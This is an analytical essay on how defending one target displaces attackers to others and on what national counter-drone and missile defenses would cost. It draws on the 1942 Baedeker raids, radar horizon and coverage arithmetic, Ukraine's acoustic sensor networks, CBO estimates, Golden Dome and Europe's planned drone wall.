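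Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, give a general rule for two targets when both sides know each other's values and the attacker chooses only where to strike. If an attack is going to happen, the state should leave the attacker preferring the target with the higher ratio of the attacker's valuation to the state's. In the example, that is the parliament, which the attacker values at twice what the government would lose, whereas it values the town at only a quarter of the government's loss there.

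Bier also considers attackers for whom any attack has a cost. If that cost is 2.5 in the example, the town is never worth striking, and cutting the chance of success at the parliament to 19% prevents the attack. Defending one target therefore doesn't always displace attacks to another. Cheap drones probably weaken this form of deterrence because they lower the cost of attacking.

Neither model covers the possibility that defending a place more heavily could attract attackers to it. Bier mentions computer hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure systems, and Mathews and Lowenberg acknowledge that terrorists might seek the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site.

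A group can also be determined to attack without being attached to one target. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, describe fundamentalist groups as determined to strike however well governments fortify, but expect them to pick the most opportune target. A group's preferences can change too. Clauset (2010) combined data on attacks, countermeasures and public opinion in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found that Palestinian groups' choices depended on public support and competition with rivals, in ways that changed over time. A rate of substitution from the 1970s is therefore a poor guide to what a different attacker would do now.

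### Whether switching serves the attacker

An attacker that switches targets only after its first choice becomes harder to attack usually regards the second as worse, since otherwise it would have gone there earlier. The switch may still do more harm to the victims. Bier points out that defenses can push terrorists toward methods that are more difficult for them, or bring less publicity, but kill more people. Sandler makes the same criticism of embassy security, because the assassinations that followed harmed society more than the attacks it prevented.

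The German "Baedeker" raids on England in 1942 are a useful wartime case. In late March, British bombers burned much of the old center of Lübeck, a medieval port on the Baltic. Hitler ordered retaliation against English towns other than London, preferably where bombing would most affect civilian life. The Luftwaffe struck Exeter, Bath, Norwich and York in late April, and Canterbury at the start of June. The raids got their name after a German official boasted that bombers would attack every building with stars in the Baedeker travel guide.

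The Germans wanted to bomb historic cities for revenge and propaganda, and weak defenses helped make the raids practical. Most of the Luftwaffe was fighting in the Soviet Union and the Mediterranean, which left a small force for England. Britain had concentrated its antiaircraft guns around London, the ports and the factories, and Bath had none. Since revenge and propaganda also made these cities attractive targets, the raids can't show how much the lack of guns mattered by itself.

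Britain responded by moving guns from other places to towns that had none. Norwich also received barrage balloons, which forced bombers to fly higher. A large force returned to Norwich on 8 May but did little damage. But Exeter's worst night came on 3–4 May, more than a week after the first raid there.

The raids on the five cities killed about 1,600 people and damaged or destroyed tens of thousands of houses, so they succeeded in hurting civilians with a small force. They had little effect on war production, and if Hitler hoped to make Britain stop bombing German cities, they failed. About a thousand British aircraft attacked Cologne on the night of 30 May, and Germany replied with the main raid on Canterbury. The most useful result for Germany may have been that a few dozen bombers a night led Britain to move guns to defend towns that mattered little to the war.

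## How much territory one radar or interceptor site can cover

The guns that Britain moved in 1942 protected only the towns where they stood. To protect a whole country, a government needs enough radars and interceptor sites to put every place within range of at least one of each. The number needed depends on how far each radar can detect drones and how far each site's interceptors can reach.

### The radar horizon

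A radar on the ground cannot detect a drone below its horizon. For a radar at height h on a smooth Earth of radius R, Pythagoras' theorem puts the horizon at a distance of about √(2Rh), which is 3.57 × √h km when h is in meters. Air bends radio waves slightly downward, which raises this to about 4.12 × √h km. The drone's height extends the distance in the same way, so the two terms add up:

Greatest detection distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √drone height), with heights in meters.

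A radar on a 30 m mast can detect a drone flying at 50 m from about 52 km away. A drone heading straight for the radar would reach it in 21 minutes at 150 km/h, or 8 minutes at 400 km/h. With the same mast, Strohmeyer's figure of 40 km for a cruise missile corresponds to one flying at about 18 m.

Because the formula uses the square root of height, quadrupling the mast's height to 120 m adds only 23 km. An aircraft can carry a radar much higher. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a Swedish-supplied Saab 340 whose radar, from an altitude of 6,000 m, can track ships, aircraft and missiles 300 to 400 km away. The formula gives about 350 km for a drone at 50 m, so the aircraft has a line of sight to about 45 times as much ground as the radar on the 30 m mast. But it has to land and refuel, so keeping one in the air constantly takes several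 aircraft.

### Weak echoes, hills and buildings

Weak echoes, rather than the horizon, usually limit how far away a radar can detect small drones. The radar's pulse spreads out on the way to the drone and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. If a radar can just detect a large target at 50 km, it can detect one that reflects 1/625 as much energy only out to 10 km, the dependable range CBO gives for small drones. Doubling that range by power alone would take a transmitter sixteen times as powerful. According to *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on acoustic drone detection, echoes from the ground also make it hard for radars to detect drones at low angles.

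Hills and buildings shorten the view further. A 100 m hill 10 km from the 30 m mast would hide a drone behind it, 30 km from the radar, unless the drone flew above about 275 m. In a town, a 40 m apartment block 1 km from the mast would hide a drone approaching behind it at 50 m until the drone was about 2 km from the radar. Defenders can put radars on hilltops and roofs, but the best sites are seldom evenly spaced.

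### The fewest sites that cover a country

Circles must overlap to cover a country without gaps. The most efficient layout is a honeycomb pattern, in which each circle of radius r adds about 2.6 × r² of new ground, or 83% of its area. Covering a country therefore takes at least about 0.385 × (the country's area) / r² sites.

Covering Ukraine's 603,700 km² would take about 93 radars with a range of 50 km. With a range of 10 km, it would take 25 times as many, or about 2,320.

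Ninety-three radars is a reasonable number for a country at war, yet UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's radar coverage is still far from complete. The formula assumes flat ground and radars that never break down. It also includes no reserves, so losing one radar would open a gap more than 70 km across, and Russia destroyed much of Ukraine's radar early in 2022. If the radars also had to detect drones flying at 20 m, each would cover a radius of only 41 km, and the minimum would rise to about 138 radars.

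Real designs use more equipment than the minimum. CBO's most complete package for a military base about 8 km on a side has four radars, although one 360-degree radar with a range of 10 km could cover the whole base on flat ground.

### Coverage and capacity

Unlike a radar, which can detect one drone after another, an interceptor can usually hit only one. A country can therefore have every town within range of an interceptor site and still not have enough interceptors at any site.

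If a raid of M drones could arrive anywhere in the country, M interceptors must be within reach of every point, even if every interceptor hits. Defending the whole country therefore takes about M interceptors for each zone, the area one site can reach in time, whereas defending a single place takes only M in total. Spreading the interceptors evenly over the country instead of grouping them at sites would save about 17% by avoiding overlaps between zones, but the number needed would still grow with both the size of the raid and the size of the country.

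The radius of a zone is the interceptor's speed multiplied by its available flight time, which is the warning time minus the time the defenders take to identify the drone and launch. The table assumes that identification and launch take five minutes, that the interceptors have enough endurance to use all the available flight time, and that the raid has 100 drones. A single radar on a 30 m mast provides the 8- and 21-minute warnings.

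| Attacking drone | Warning | Interceptor speed | Zone radius | Zones to cover Ukraine | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km/h | 21 min | 300 km/h | 80 km | 36 | 3,600 |
| 400 km/h | 8 min | 300 km/h | 15 km | 1,030 | 103,000 |
| 400 km/h | 8 min | 450 km/h | 22.5 km | 460 | 46,000 |
| 400 km/h | 16 min | 300 km/h | 55 km | 77 | 7,700 |

The faster drone raises the number of interceptors needed almost thirtyfold, although the raid is no larger. Making the interceptors 50% faster cuts that number by more than half. Doubling the warning time cuts it by more than nine-tenths, because the five minutes before launch take up most of the eight-minute warning. Launching after two minutes instead of five would cut the number by the same amount as doubling the interceptors' speed.

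Ukraine's recent experience fits this. Eight Ukrainian companies said last winter that their interceptors were ready for jet-powered drones, but Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, reports that speed was not enough. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, describes the war as becoming a contest over reaction time. A 300 km/h interceptor cannot catch a 400 km/h drone from behind, so it has to meet the drone from ahead and gets only one try.

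The totals in the table are a worst case and are probably much too high for long-range drones. A drone heading for a town 300 km inside the country has to cross other sites' zones first. With 1,030 sites about 26 km apart, it would pass roughly a dozen of them, so nine interceptors at each could meet 100 drones that all flew the same route. If radars tracked the raid from the border, the town would also have 45 minutes of warning instead of eight for drones flying at 400 km/h. The full totals apply to places near the border or the front, and to small drones launched nearby.

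Requiring M interceptors within reach of every point is also a form of the every-site standard, and the cost grows with the number of zones for the same reason it grew with the number of sites in the Lotto game. Under the total-loss standard, a country could accept fewer interceptors in each zone. With 20 in every zone, 80 drones could get through if 100 attacked one town near the border. If the attacker instead sent two drones to each of 50 towns in different zones, the defenders would have enough interceptors for all of them.

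Capacity is less useful when detection is poor. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) models a team of interceptor drones guarding a single site. The time they need to defeat a swarm is the delay before they detect it plus the time they take to fight it, which depends on how many attackers they can engage at once. In simulations, the defenders achieved 99.9% neutralization efficiency with perfect sensing and 85.6% with imperfect sensing. The model assumes that interceptors are faster than attackers, so it applies better to propeller drones than to jet-powered ones.

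### Ukraine's acoustic network

Ukraine has filled many of the gaps in its radar coverage with microphones. Its largest acoustic network, Sky Fortress, began when two engineers put a microphone and a cell phone on a six-foot pole, according to Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). By mid-2025 the network had about 14,000 sensors, each costing $400 to $1,000, and NATO had committed money for 15,000 newer ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*. At $1,000 each, 14,000 sensors would cost $14 million. Tom Goffus, a NATO official, put the cost of covering the whole country below 1,000 m at under €50 million, in remarks quoted in Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*.

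The sensors use small curved dishes to focus sound on a microphone. Ukraine mounts them on radio towers, telephone poles and other high points, according to Warsight's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026). Software trained on recordings picks out the sound of a drone or cruise missile.

Little has been published about how Sky Fortress calculates positions, but Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FENEK Acoustic Systems Now Capable of Detecting Cruise Missiles* explains the method for another Ukrainian system. Each FENEK sensor has several microphones. Sound reaches them at slightly different times, and the differences show which direction it came from. One sensor can't measure the drone's distance, so a computer finds where the direction lines from several sensors cross.

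Acoustic sensors locate drones only approximately. The developers of Zvook, a smaller Ukrainian network, were working in 2024 on a sensor accurate to about 5°, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At 5 km, a 5° error misplaces a drone by more than 400 m. Sound also takes about 15 seconds to travel that far, during which a drone moves about 700 m at 180 km/h or 2 km at 500 km/h. A computer can correct for the delay if the drone keeps a steady course.

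Zvook's sensors can detect drones up to 5 km away, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. At that range, the formula gives a minimum of about 9,300 sensors for Ukraine, close to the 9,500 that an American general reported for Sky Fortress in 2024. The match may be a coincidence, because Sky Fortress sensors may have a different range from Zvook's. FENEK detects Shaheds only up to 3 km away, which would raise the minimum to about 25,800.

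Locating a drone by crossing lines also requires at least two sensors within range. If all 14,000 sensors could detect drones up to 5 km away in every direction, an average point in Ukraine would be within range of just under two sensors. Russia occupies part of the country, so the real density is somewhat higher. Still, "covering the entire nation" probably means that a drone cannot fly far without passing a sensor, not that Ukraine knows the exact position of every drone at every moment.

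Gun crews often need only a drone's approximate route. Sky Fortress sends its tracks to crews with tablets, who drive to where the drones will pass. If a machine gun reaches 2 km, covering Ukraine with stationary guns would take about 58,000 of them. A crew that has 15 minutes to drive at 60 km/h can protect the area within about 17 km of its starting point, which reduces the minimum to about 800 crews. If a faster drone leaves only six minutes, the minimum rises to about 3,600. Even with good tracking, a crew can fire at only one drone at a time.

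#### Noise and new engines

Wind, vehicles and machinery can drown out a drone. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) used Zvook's recordings to train software to recognize small drones. Most of the training clips came from microphones on towers, but all the clips of small drones came from microphones about 1 m above the ground. Their best version recognized 97% of the nine-second clips containing a small drone in a set of winter recordings, which they had also used to adjust the software. It recognized only 74% in spring recordings from combat zones in new locations.

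It raised false alarms on roughly 0.3% of the clips without a small drone. A sensor records 9,600 such clips a day, so the same rate would produce about 27 false alarms a day from every sensor. The rate may be lower on a quiet night, since most of those test clips contained other aircraft. Even so, a large network has to check each alarm against neighboring sensors or have a person listen to the recording.

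New engines are also a problem because the software recognizes only sounds similar to those in its training recordings. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that when Russia altered the noise of its drones, the accuracy of Sky Fortress fell by only 3%. Those were presumably propeller drones, whose loud engines are easy to hear, and jets may be harder to detect. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors*, reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks some jets may get past the microphones by approaching silently at the end of their flight. Even if a sensor detects a jet 5 km away, the jet can reach it in 36 seconds at 500 km/h, so useful warning has to come from sensors much farther out.

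The network may also be vulnerable to decoys and cyberattacks, according to NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a note from the NATO command that coordinates aid to Ukraine. The note adds that losing a few sensors does little damage, since they are cheap to replace and the rest keep working.

Small drones are too quiet for a network this sparse to detect. Zvook makes a separate sensor for them with a range of 150 to 450 m, and recommends placing one every 400 to 600 m. Covering Ukraine with a square grid at that spacing would take between 1.7 and 3.8 million sensors. The company proposes using these sensors for the front line, nearby cities and supply routes, which most small drones can reach.

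## What official estimates say national coverage would cost

The most complete public estimates of what radars and interceptor sites cost come from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for the US Congress and doesn't recommend policies. It published a study of cruise missile defense in February 2021, one of national missile defense in May 2026, and one of defenses against small drones in July 2026. None focuses on long-range attack drones like the Shahed, but they are still a good guide to how cost grows with the area defended, because each defense grows in a different way.

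### A radar fence against cruise missiles

A cruise missile is in effect a small, pilotless jet aircraft that carries a warhead. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* estimated that the cheapest designs for protecting the 48 contiguous states would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion to buy and operate for 20 years. These designs combine radars in the air or in orbit with surface-to-air missiles and fighter aircraft. Defending Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories would cost extra.

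Other designs would cost up to $465 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO*. Estimates ranged from $13 billion to $97 billion for the initial purchase, and from $700 million to $18 billion a year for operation and support. If the highest figures belong to the same design, operating and supporting it for 20 years would make up more than three-quarters of its total cost.

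CBO considered radar range the most important factor in whether the defense would work, and radar height the main influence on range. It calculated what each of five kinds of radar would need to keep an unbroken watch around the contiguous United States for a missile flying at 300 feet (about 90 m). The last column of the table comes from the horizon formula, not from CBO.

| Radar carried by | Height | Stations for a continuous perimeter | Equipment to buy | Horizon for a missile at 300 feet |
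|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground towers | 700 feet | 150 | 150 radar sites | 100 km |
| Tethered balloons | 10,000 feet | 50 | 75 balloon systems | 270 km |
| Converted airliners | 30,000 feet | 31 | 124 aircraft | 430 km |
| High-altitude drones | 60,000 feet | 23 | 64 aircraft | 600 km |
| Satellites | 600 miles | Not applicable | 78 satellites | Not applicable |

The number of stations multiplied by the distance to the horizon is between 13,000 and 15,000 km for every kind of radar except the satellites, which don't stay over one place. The product is nearly constant, as expected for a fence, because a radar with six times the range replaces about six others. It would replace about 36 if the radars had to cover the whole interior without gaps.

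CBO doubted that the defense would work well even with good radars. Defenders would have very little time to distinguish each missile from the many civilian aircraft in American skies before firing. An attacker could also overwhelm even a nationwide system by sending enough missiles at one place. *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'* (Sherman, 2021) adds that a missile launched from just outside the border or coast could still get through.

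### Thirty-five regional sectors

Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a national missile shield, began with an executive order in January 2025. The Pentagon has published few details of the design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) priced its own design that would meet the order's aims. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

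About 60% of that money would go on 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, which would try to hit intercontinental missiles in the first few minutes after launch, not drones. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the whole constellation could engage only ten missiles at once, because at any moment most of the satellites would be over the wrong part of the Earth. CBO estimates that the system would cost $448 billion without the satellites (Defense One, 2026).

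A layer of 35 regional sectors matters most for protecting a population. Each sector covers about 270,000 km², a little under half the size of Ukraine. New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, reports CBO's estimate that the sectors would cost $93 billion to acquire and $4.7 billion a year to operate, or $187 billion over 20 years. That total is 16% of the cost of the full system and 42% of the cost without the space interceptors. Each sector would average about $2.7 billion to acquire and $134 million a year to run.

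According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7800 Space Interceptors*, each sector contains a command center, one large radar, 24 smaller radars, and 148 interceptors of five types.

| Interceptor | Number in each sector | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot MSE | 84 | Ballistic missiles, some aircraft and cruise missiles |
| THAAD | 32 | Ballistic missiles |
| SM-6 Block IB | 20 | Hypersonic and cruise missiles |
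| Glide-Phase Interceptor | 8 | Hypersonic gliders |
| SM-3 Block IB | 4 | Ballistic missiles |

Only the Patriots and SM-6s, 104 missiles per sector, would be much use against low-flying aircraft. A raid of more than 104 drones into one sector would exhaust them even if every missile hit. The 35 sectors together would have 3,640, which would last about ten days at the rate Russia was launching drones in May 2026.

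The radars are also thinly spread. A radar on a 30 m mast can detect low-flying drones out to 52 km. At that range, a sector's 25 radars would cover less than four-fifths of it, even with no overlap. Taller towers would increase coverage, and CBO never intended the sectors as a complete defense against drones. It chose the number of sectors to provide "some terminal coverage to the entire country", meaning some chance of stopping a missile in the last part of its flight.

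CBO judged that the full system could engage every missile in an attack by a country like North Korea, or in a small attack by Russia or China. It also warned that "fully engage" does not mean "fully defeat", according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome-style missile shield could cost up to $1.2T over 20 years*. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system.

Other outside estimates vary even more. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Most of that spread comes from space interceptors, so the range is little help in estimating the cost of defending towns against drones.

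### The price of protecting one base

CBO based its small-drone estimate on a military base 5 miles on a side (25 square miles), which it judged large enough to hold the important parts of most American bases. The most complete of its five packages has four radars at the corners, twelve radio jammers around the edge, four interceptor systems with several interceptors each, sixteen handheld jammers, and a command system to connect them. The package costs about $74 million to buy and install, and $5 million a year to support.

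The $5 million excludes the crew because CBO expected the services to use soldiers they already have. If the Army had to add soldiers, the 66-person company at each site would cost $6.6 million a year, more than the support costs. The equipment would also need replacing after only four or five years because of wear or new kinds of drone.

A cheaper option is to buy only the jammers, for about $13 million per base, but they would stop only radio-controlled drones. Sixteen handheld jammers would cost about $1 million, but each has a range of about 550 yards, so soldiers would already have to be close to the drone.

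CBO assumed that costs rise in direct proportion to the number of bases defended, because bases are far apart and a small drone threatens only what is near its launch point. The exception is research and development, on which the Pentagon already spends over $300 million a year. CBO expects that spending to continue however many bases get defenses.

The federal database that CBO used lists 824 American military installations. Giving each the full package would cost about $61 billion, plus $4.1 billion a year for support. That would protect about 20,600 square miles, an area equal to 0.7% of the contiguous United States.

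### From bases to the whole country

CBO did not estimate the cost of protecting everyone from small drones. The national figures below are extrapolations that multiply CBO's price for one base, and they depend heavily on how much ground one package can protect.

The contiguous United States has about 2.96 million square miles of land, enough for about 118,400 squares the size of CBO's base. Equipping each square at $74 million would cost about $8.8 trillion, more than seven times CBO's total for a national missile defense. Putting a company in every square would require 7.8 million soldiers.

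But a package protects an area that extends well beyond its base. CBO puts that area at 557 square miles, so about 5,300 packages would cover the country for roughly $390 billion. This wide layout would have far fewer weapons than the dense one, with one interceptor system for every 139 square miles instead of one for every 6.

Over 20 years, each site would need four or five purchases of equipment, plus support and a crew. This would cost $528 million if the equipment lasts five years and $602 million if it lasts four. These figures are slightly too high because some of the towers and cables would not need replacing each time.

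The table also shows the cost of protecting only urban land. That estimate assumes about 100,000 square miles of urban land with 270 million residents, roughly 80% of the population. These are round numbers, and the cost is proportional to the area.

| Land protected | Area per package | Packages | First purchase | Support and crews per year | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous US | 25 sq mi | 118,400 | $8.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $63–71 trillion |
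| Contiguous US | 557 sq mi | 5,300 | $390 billion | $62 billion | $2.8–3.2 trillion |
| Urban land only | 25 sq mi | 4,000 | $296 billion | $46 billion | $2.1–2.4 trillion |
| Urban land only | 557 sq mi | 180 | $13 billion | $2 billion | $95–108 billion |

#### Which area to believe

The figure of 557 square miles is probably too high. To protect that much ground, the package would have to reach 9 or 10 miles beyond the edge of the base, but CBO puts the dependable range of the radars at only a little over 6 miles. An interceptor may be able to fly farther, but it can't be aimed without a radar track. CBO gives 302 square miles for a package with the same radars and jammers but no interceptors, which is consistent with a range of 6 to 7 miles. At 302 square miles per package, equipping the contiguous United States would cost about $725 billion.

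Even that assumes flat ground, no interference and coverage circles that fit together without gaps or overlap. Allowing for overlap would add about a fifth to the number of packages. CBO also assumed ideal conditions for every system it considered, and towns don't offer them. Planners near a town might have to give up certain weapons or limit how far they can use them, because wreckage could fall on people.

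However, a 25-square-mile block in the middle of a defended country would not need a full package of its own, because neighboring blocks' radars would cover much of it and many of their interceptors could reach it. The $8.8 trillion estimate gives every block the defenses of an isolated base, so it is much more than complete coverage requires. Covering the country against a few small drones would probably cost something nearer the lower estimates. If hundreds arrived at one town, the widely spaced layout would fail quickly, and the government would have to add interceptors until the cost approached the higher estimates.

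The $13 billion figure for urban land is too low because it assumes that 180 packages could cover all of that land, which is spread across many separate towns. If 2,500 towns were too far apart to share a package, giving each town one would cost $185 billion, and large cities would need several.

#### Cost per person

A package costs the same wherever it is installed, so the cost per person depends on how many people live within its range. The next table uses assumed densities of 10,000 people per square mile for a city, 2,000 for a suburb and 20 for the countryside. The annual figures include support, crews and replacement every five years.

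| Place | First purchase per person, 25 sq mi | First purchase per person, 557 sq mi | Annual cost per person, 25 sq mi | Annual cost per person, 557 sq mi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | $296 | $13 | $106 | $5 |
| Suburb | $1,480 | $66 | $528 | $24 |
| Countryside | $148,000 | $6,640 | $52,800 | $2,370 |

Protecting people this way is affordable in cities even with the dense layout, but not in the countryside, where even the wide layout would cost a family of four about $9,500 a year.

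Protecting urban land would cover four-fifths of the population for about 3% of the cost of protecting all the land, which is a strong argument for starting with the cities under the total-loss standard. The remaining fifth is still more than 60 million people, and protecting them would account for nearly all of the extra $8.5 trillion in the dense layout. A government that wanted to protect them would do better to look for a cheaper defense than a scaled-down military base.

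### Three ways costs grow

The cost of a perimeter defense grows with the length of the border. A square country of area A has a border of 4 × √A, so a country with four times the area has only twice as much border to guard. The cost of full coverage grows with area, so four times the area costs four times as much to cover. The cost of defending separate sites depends on the number of sites, regardless of how much empty land lies between them.

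The cost of CBO's cruise missile radars grows with the length of the perimeter, the cost of the regional sectors grows with the area, and the cost of the small-drone packages grows with the number of sites until the sites touch each other. The contiguous United States is nearly 13 times the size of Ukraine, so full coverage of the same quality would cost nearly 13 times as much. A perimeter would cost only about 3.6 times as much if the two countries had similar shapes.

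Covering only the perimeter instead of the interior saves more when each station has a shorter range. CBO estimated that surrounding the contiguous United States would take 150 towers with a horizon of about 100 km. Covering the whole interior with the same towers would take about 300, twice as many. Radars with a range of 10 km, which is typical against small drones, would need about 1,500 sites for a perimeter and 29,500 for the interior. The perimeter would then cost about a twentieth as much, but it would be of little use against small drones launched inside it.

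Short range also makes each square mile more expensive to defend. Over 20 years, the regional sectors would cost about $51,000 per square mile, while the small-drone packages would cost about $950,000 at the widest spacing and $21 million at the closest.

None of the three rules includes the size of the raid. Every part of a perimeter needs enough interceptors within reach to stop the whole raid, so doubling the raid doubles the number of interceptors needed, as it does with full coverage. A perimeter also has no defenses behind it to stop drones that get through.

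### Europe's drone wall

*EU vows haste in 'drone wall' plan for eastern borders* (Höller, 2025) reported that EU officials promised in September 2025 to work quickly on a "drone wall" along the bloc's eastern borders, and that companies were already competing for a part in it. The name suggests a perimeter defense, which looks affordable because of the perimeter rule.

CBO's price for a package of defenses against small drones allows a rough estimate of the cost of wider coverage. If one package protects 557 square miles, it covers a strip of border about 40 km long. A 3,000 km line, roughly the distance from northern Finland to the Black Sea, would take 75 packages and cost about $5.6 billion to buy, plus nearly $900 million a year for support and crews. Covering about 4 million km², close to the area of the whole EU, would take some 2,800 packages and cost about $205 billion to buy, nearly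 forty times as much as the border line.

A single line of this kind would be weak against the drones that worry eastern Europe most. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h would cross a strip 40 km deep in less than five minutes, and CBO did not design the package for such fast targets. Each additional line would cost as much as the first, and adding enough of them would turn the wall into area defense and eliminate the savings.

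The plans already extend beyond a defensive line in the east. In July 2026, the European Commission proposed Eastern Flank Watch and a counter-drone initiative as separate projects, according to HNonline.sk's *Protidronová iniciatíva aj stráženie východného krídla. Eurokomisia navrhuje päť nových obranných projektov* (2026). Eastern Flank Watch involves 13 EU countries, Norway and Ukraine, while the counter-drone initiative involves 26 of the EU's 27 members and the same two partners. Many of those 26 are far from Russia, so a fence in the east would do little against drones launched near their own airports and power stations. For these countries, the cost of defence would depend on the number of sites to protect.

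The wall has no single budget to compare with these figures, because the money comes from several sources. Eastern EU countries asked in June for a common system with EU funding, according to Libertad Digital's *Los países del flanco Este de la UE piden activar la iniciativa* (2026). In late September, EU governments approved five joint defense projects, including one on drones and one on the eastern border. The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026) reports that the projects can receive money from the European Defence Industry Programme for initial deployment, and perhaps more later from a planned European Competitiveness Fund.

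The most concrete figure comes from a request by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which asked the Commission that month for extra money to counter drones. Lithuania's defense minister did not disclose the amount, but the Finnish newspaper Iltalehti put it at €500 million, according to EUalive's *Baltic states seek EU funds for counter-drone capabilities*. At $1.15 to the euro, that would buy nearly eight of CBO's packages, enough for about 300 km of border, but would leave nothing to pay crews. Sensors alone would cost much less. A NATO official estimated that covering all of Ukraine with microphones would cost less than €50 million, under a tenth of the reported Baltic request.

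Money may not be the main constraint. Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026) describes a confidential EU report that found investment in counter-drone systems grew sixfold in 2025, but only a third of the programs will deliver by 2030. According to the report, this is because purchasing is fragmented and companies struggle to keep up with changes in drones. NATO also aims to have a first counter-drone capability in 2027 under its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, according to Adamowski's *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (2026). If equipment lasts only four or five years, as CBO assumes, some of what Europe buys now will need replacing before the slower programs deliver.

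### A cheaper design that covers less

CBO's critics have answered its estimates in two ways. Some accept the prices but want to defend less, and others dispute the prices.

*North America Is a Region, Too*, a 2022 design for cruise missile defense by Karako, Williams and several colleagues at CSIS, takes the first approach. The design would cost $32.7 billion over 20 years, less than half of CBO's lowest figure, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Radars that bounce signals off the upper atmosphere would give early warning from thousands of kilometers away. Existing air traffic and weather radars would help follow the missiles inland. The main defenses would be in five "prioritized areas", mostly along the coasts.

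Each area would be a little over 500 km across and cover about 200,000 km². The basic template has 19 towers with radars and cameras, 48 medium-range interceptors at four locations, and eight long-range interceptors near the center. A missile heading for the center would spend almost 15 minutes within range of the towers. Later upgrades would widen some areas to about 700 km across and raise the number of medium-range interceptors to 72.

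Wes Rumbaugh, who worked on the costs, told CSIS's audience that most of the gap between the two estimates came from their different assumptions. CBO's designs had to monitor the whole perimeter, and several did so with aircraft kept in the air around the clock. CBO also relied on fighters to identify and shoot down missiles. The CSIS design replaces most of those aircraft with towers and ground-launched missiles. Rumbaugh assumed that existing phone towers could hold many of the radars, and acknowledged that building new towers would raise the cost.

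Part of the difference comes from how CSIS and CBO count running costs. CSIS phased in its equipment over eight years, so its total includes fewer than 20 years of running costs for most of that equipment. Counting 20 full years, as CBO did, would bring running costs alone to about $24.5 billion. Karako told Air Force Magazine that spending in the first eight years would not exceed $2.5 billion a year, or $20 billion in all, so the total would probably stay below $50 billion even with CBO's method.

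The larger difference is coverage. The CSIS design defends five areas of 200,000 km² each, which together equal about 13% of the area of the contiguous United States, though some of the defended area would be sea. The design costs less in total because it covers less territory, but it defends that territory more densely, at about $33,000 per km² compared with about $10,000 for CBO's cheapest design. Upgrading all five areas to the larger radius would raise the share to about a quarter.

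Karako thinks this is the right choice. "We're not going to be able to defend every acre of North America," he told Breaking Defense in 2021. He wanted denser defenses for a shorter list of sites, consisting of the main political, military and economic centers. He thought CBO's figures supported this approach because they showed how expensive it would be to cover the country with ground radars and point defenses.

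This argument is more persuasive for an attack on American forces than for one on the population, because someone attacking the population could avoid the five areas. A country that can't afford to cover every acre might also still be able to cover most of its people, since so many of them live on a small share of the land.

### The dispute over legacy prices

General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, disputes the prices. He told a conference in May 2026 that CBO had taken older technology and multiplied it "by the geography" of the country, according to Breaking Defense's *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). He argues that the military designed those systems to defend single points far from home, that they need too many people to run, and that a national defense should be designed differently. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion and says an operational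 system will protect the whole country by the summer of 2028.

The two totals are not directly comparable, because Guetlein's covers about ten years and CBO's covers 20, and other Pentagon budgets may pay for some of the interceptors. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026), David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security division, says that CBO priced the executive order, not the Pentagon's plan, and that the Golden Dome office refused its requests for a briefing. This makes it hard to tell how much of the $1 trillion gap comes from better technology and how much from a smaller system. Guetlein has said that he won't buy space interceptors if they prove unaffordable, and leaving them out would remove most of the gap without any improvement in technology.

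His objection applies more strongly to the extrapolations for small drones, which take the price of equipment for a few hundred bases and multiply it by thousands. CBO expected prices to stay about the same even as the Pentagon bought more, because many companies make similar systems. Orders for 100,000 sites might lower prices a lot, or might run into shortages of parts and trained people.

Short-range weapons still require many sites to cover the country, so the total depends on how far the cost of each site can fall. If equipment cost a tenth as much, the dense layout would still cost $880 billion to buy. To match the 20-year cost of the regional sectors, each 25-square-mile site would have to cost $1.6 million over 20 years instead of $528 million. Discounts on existing equipment and crews could not reduce the cost that far.

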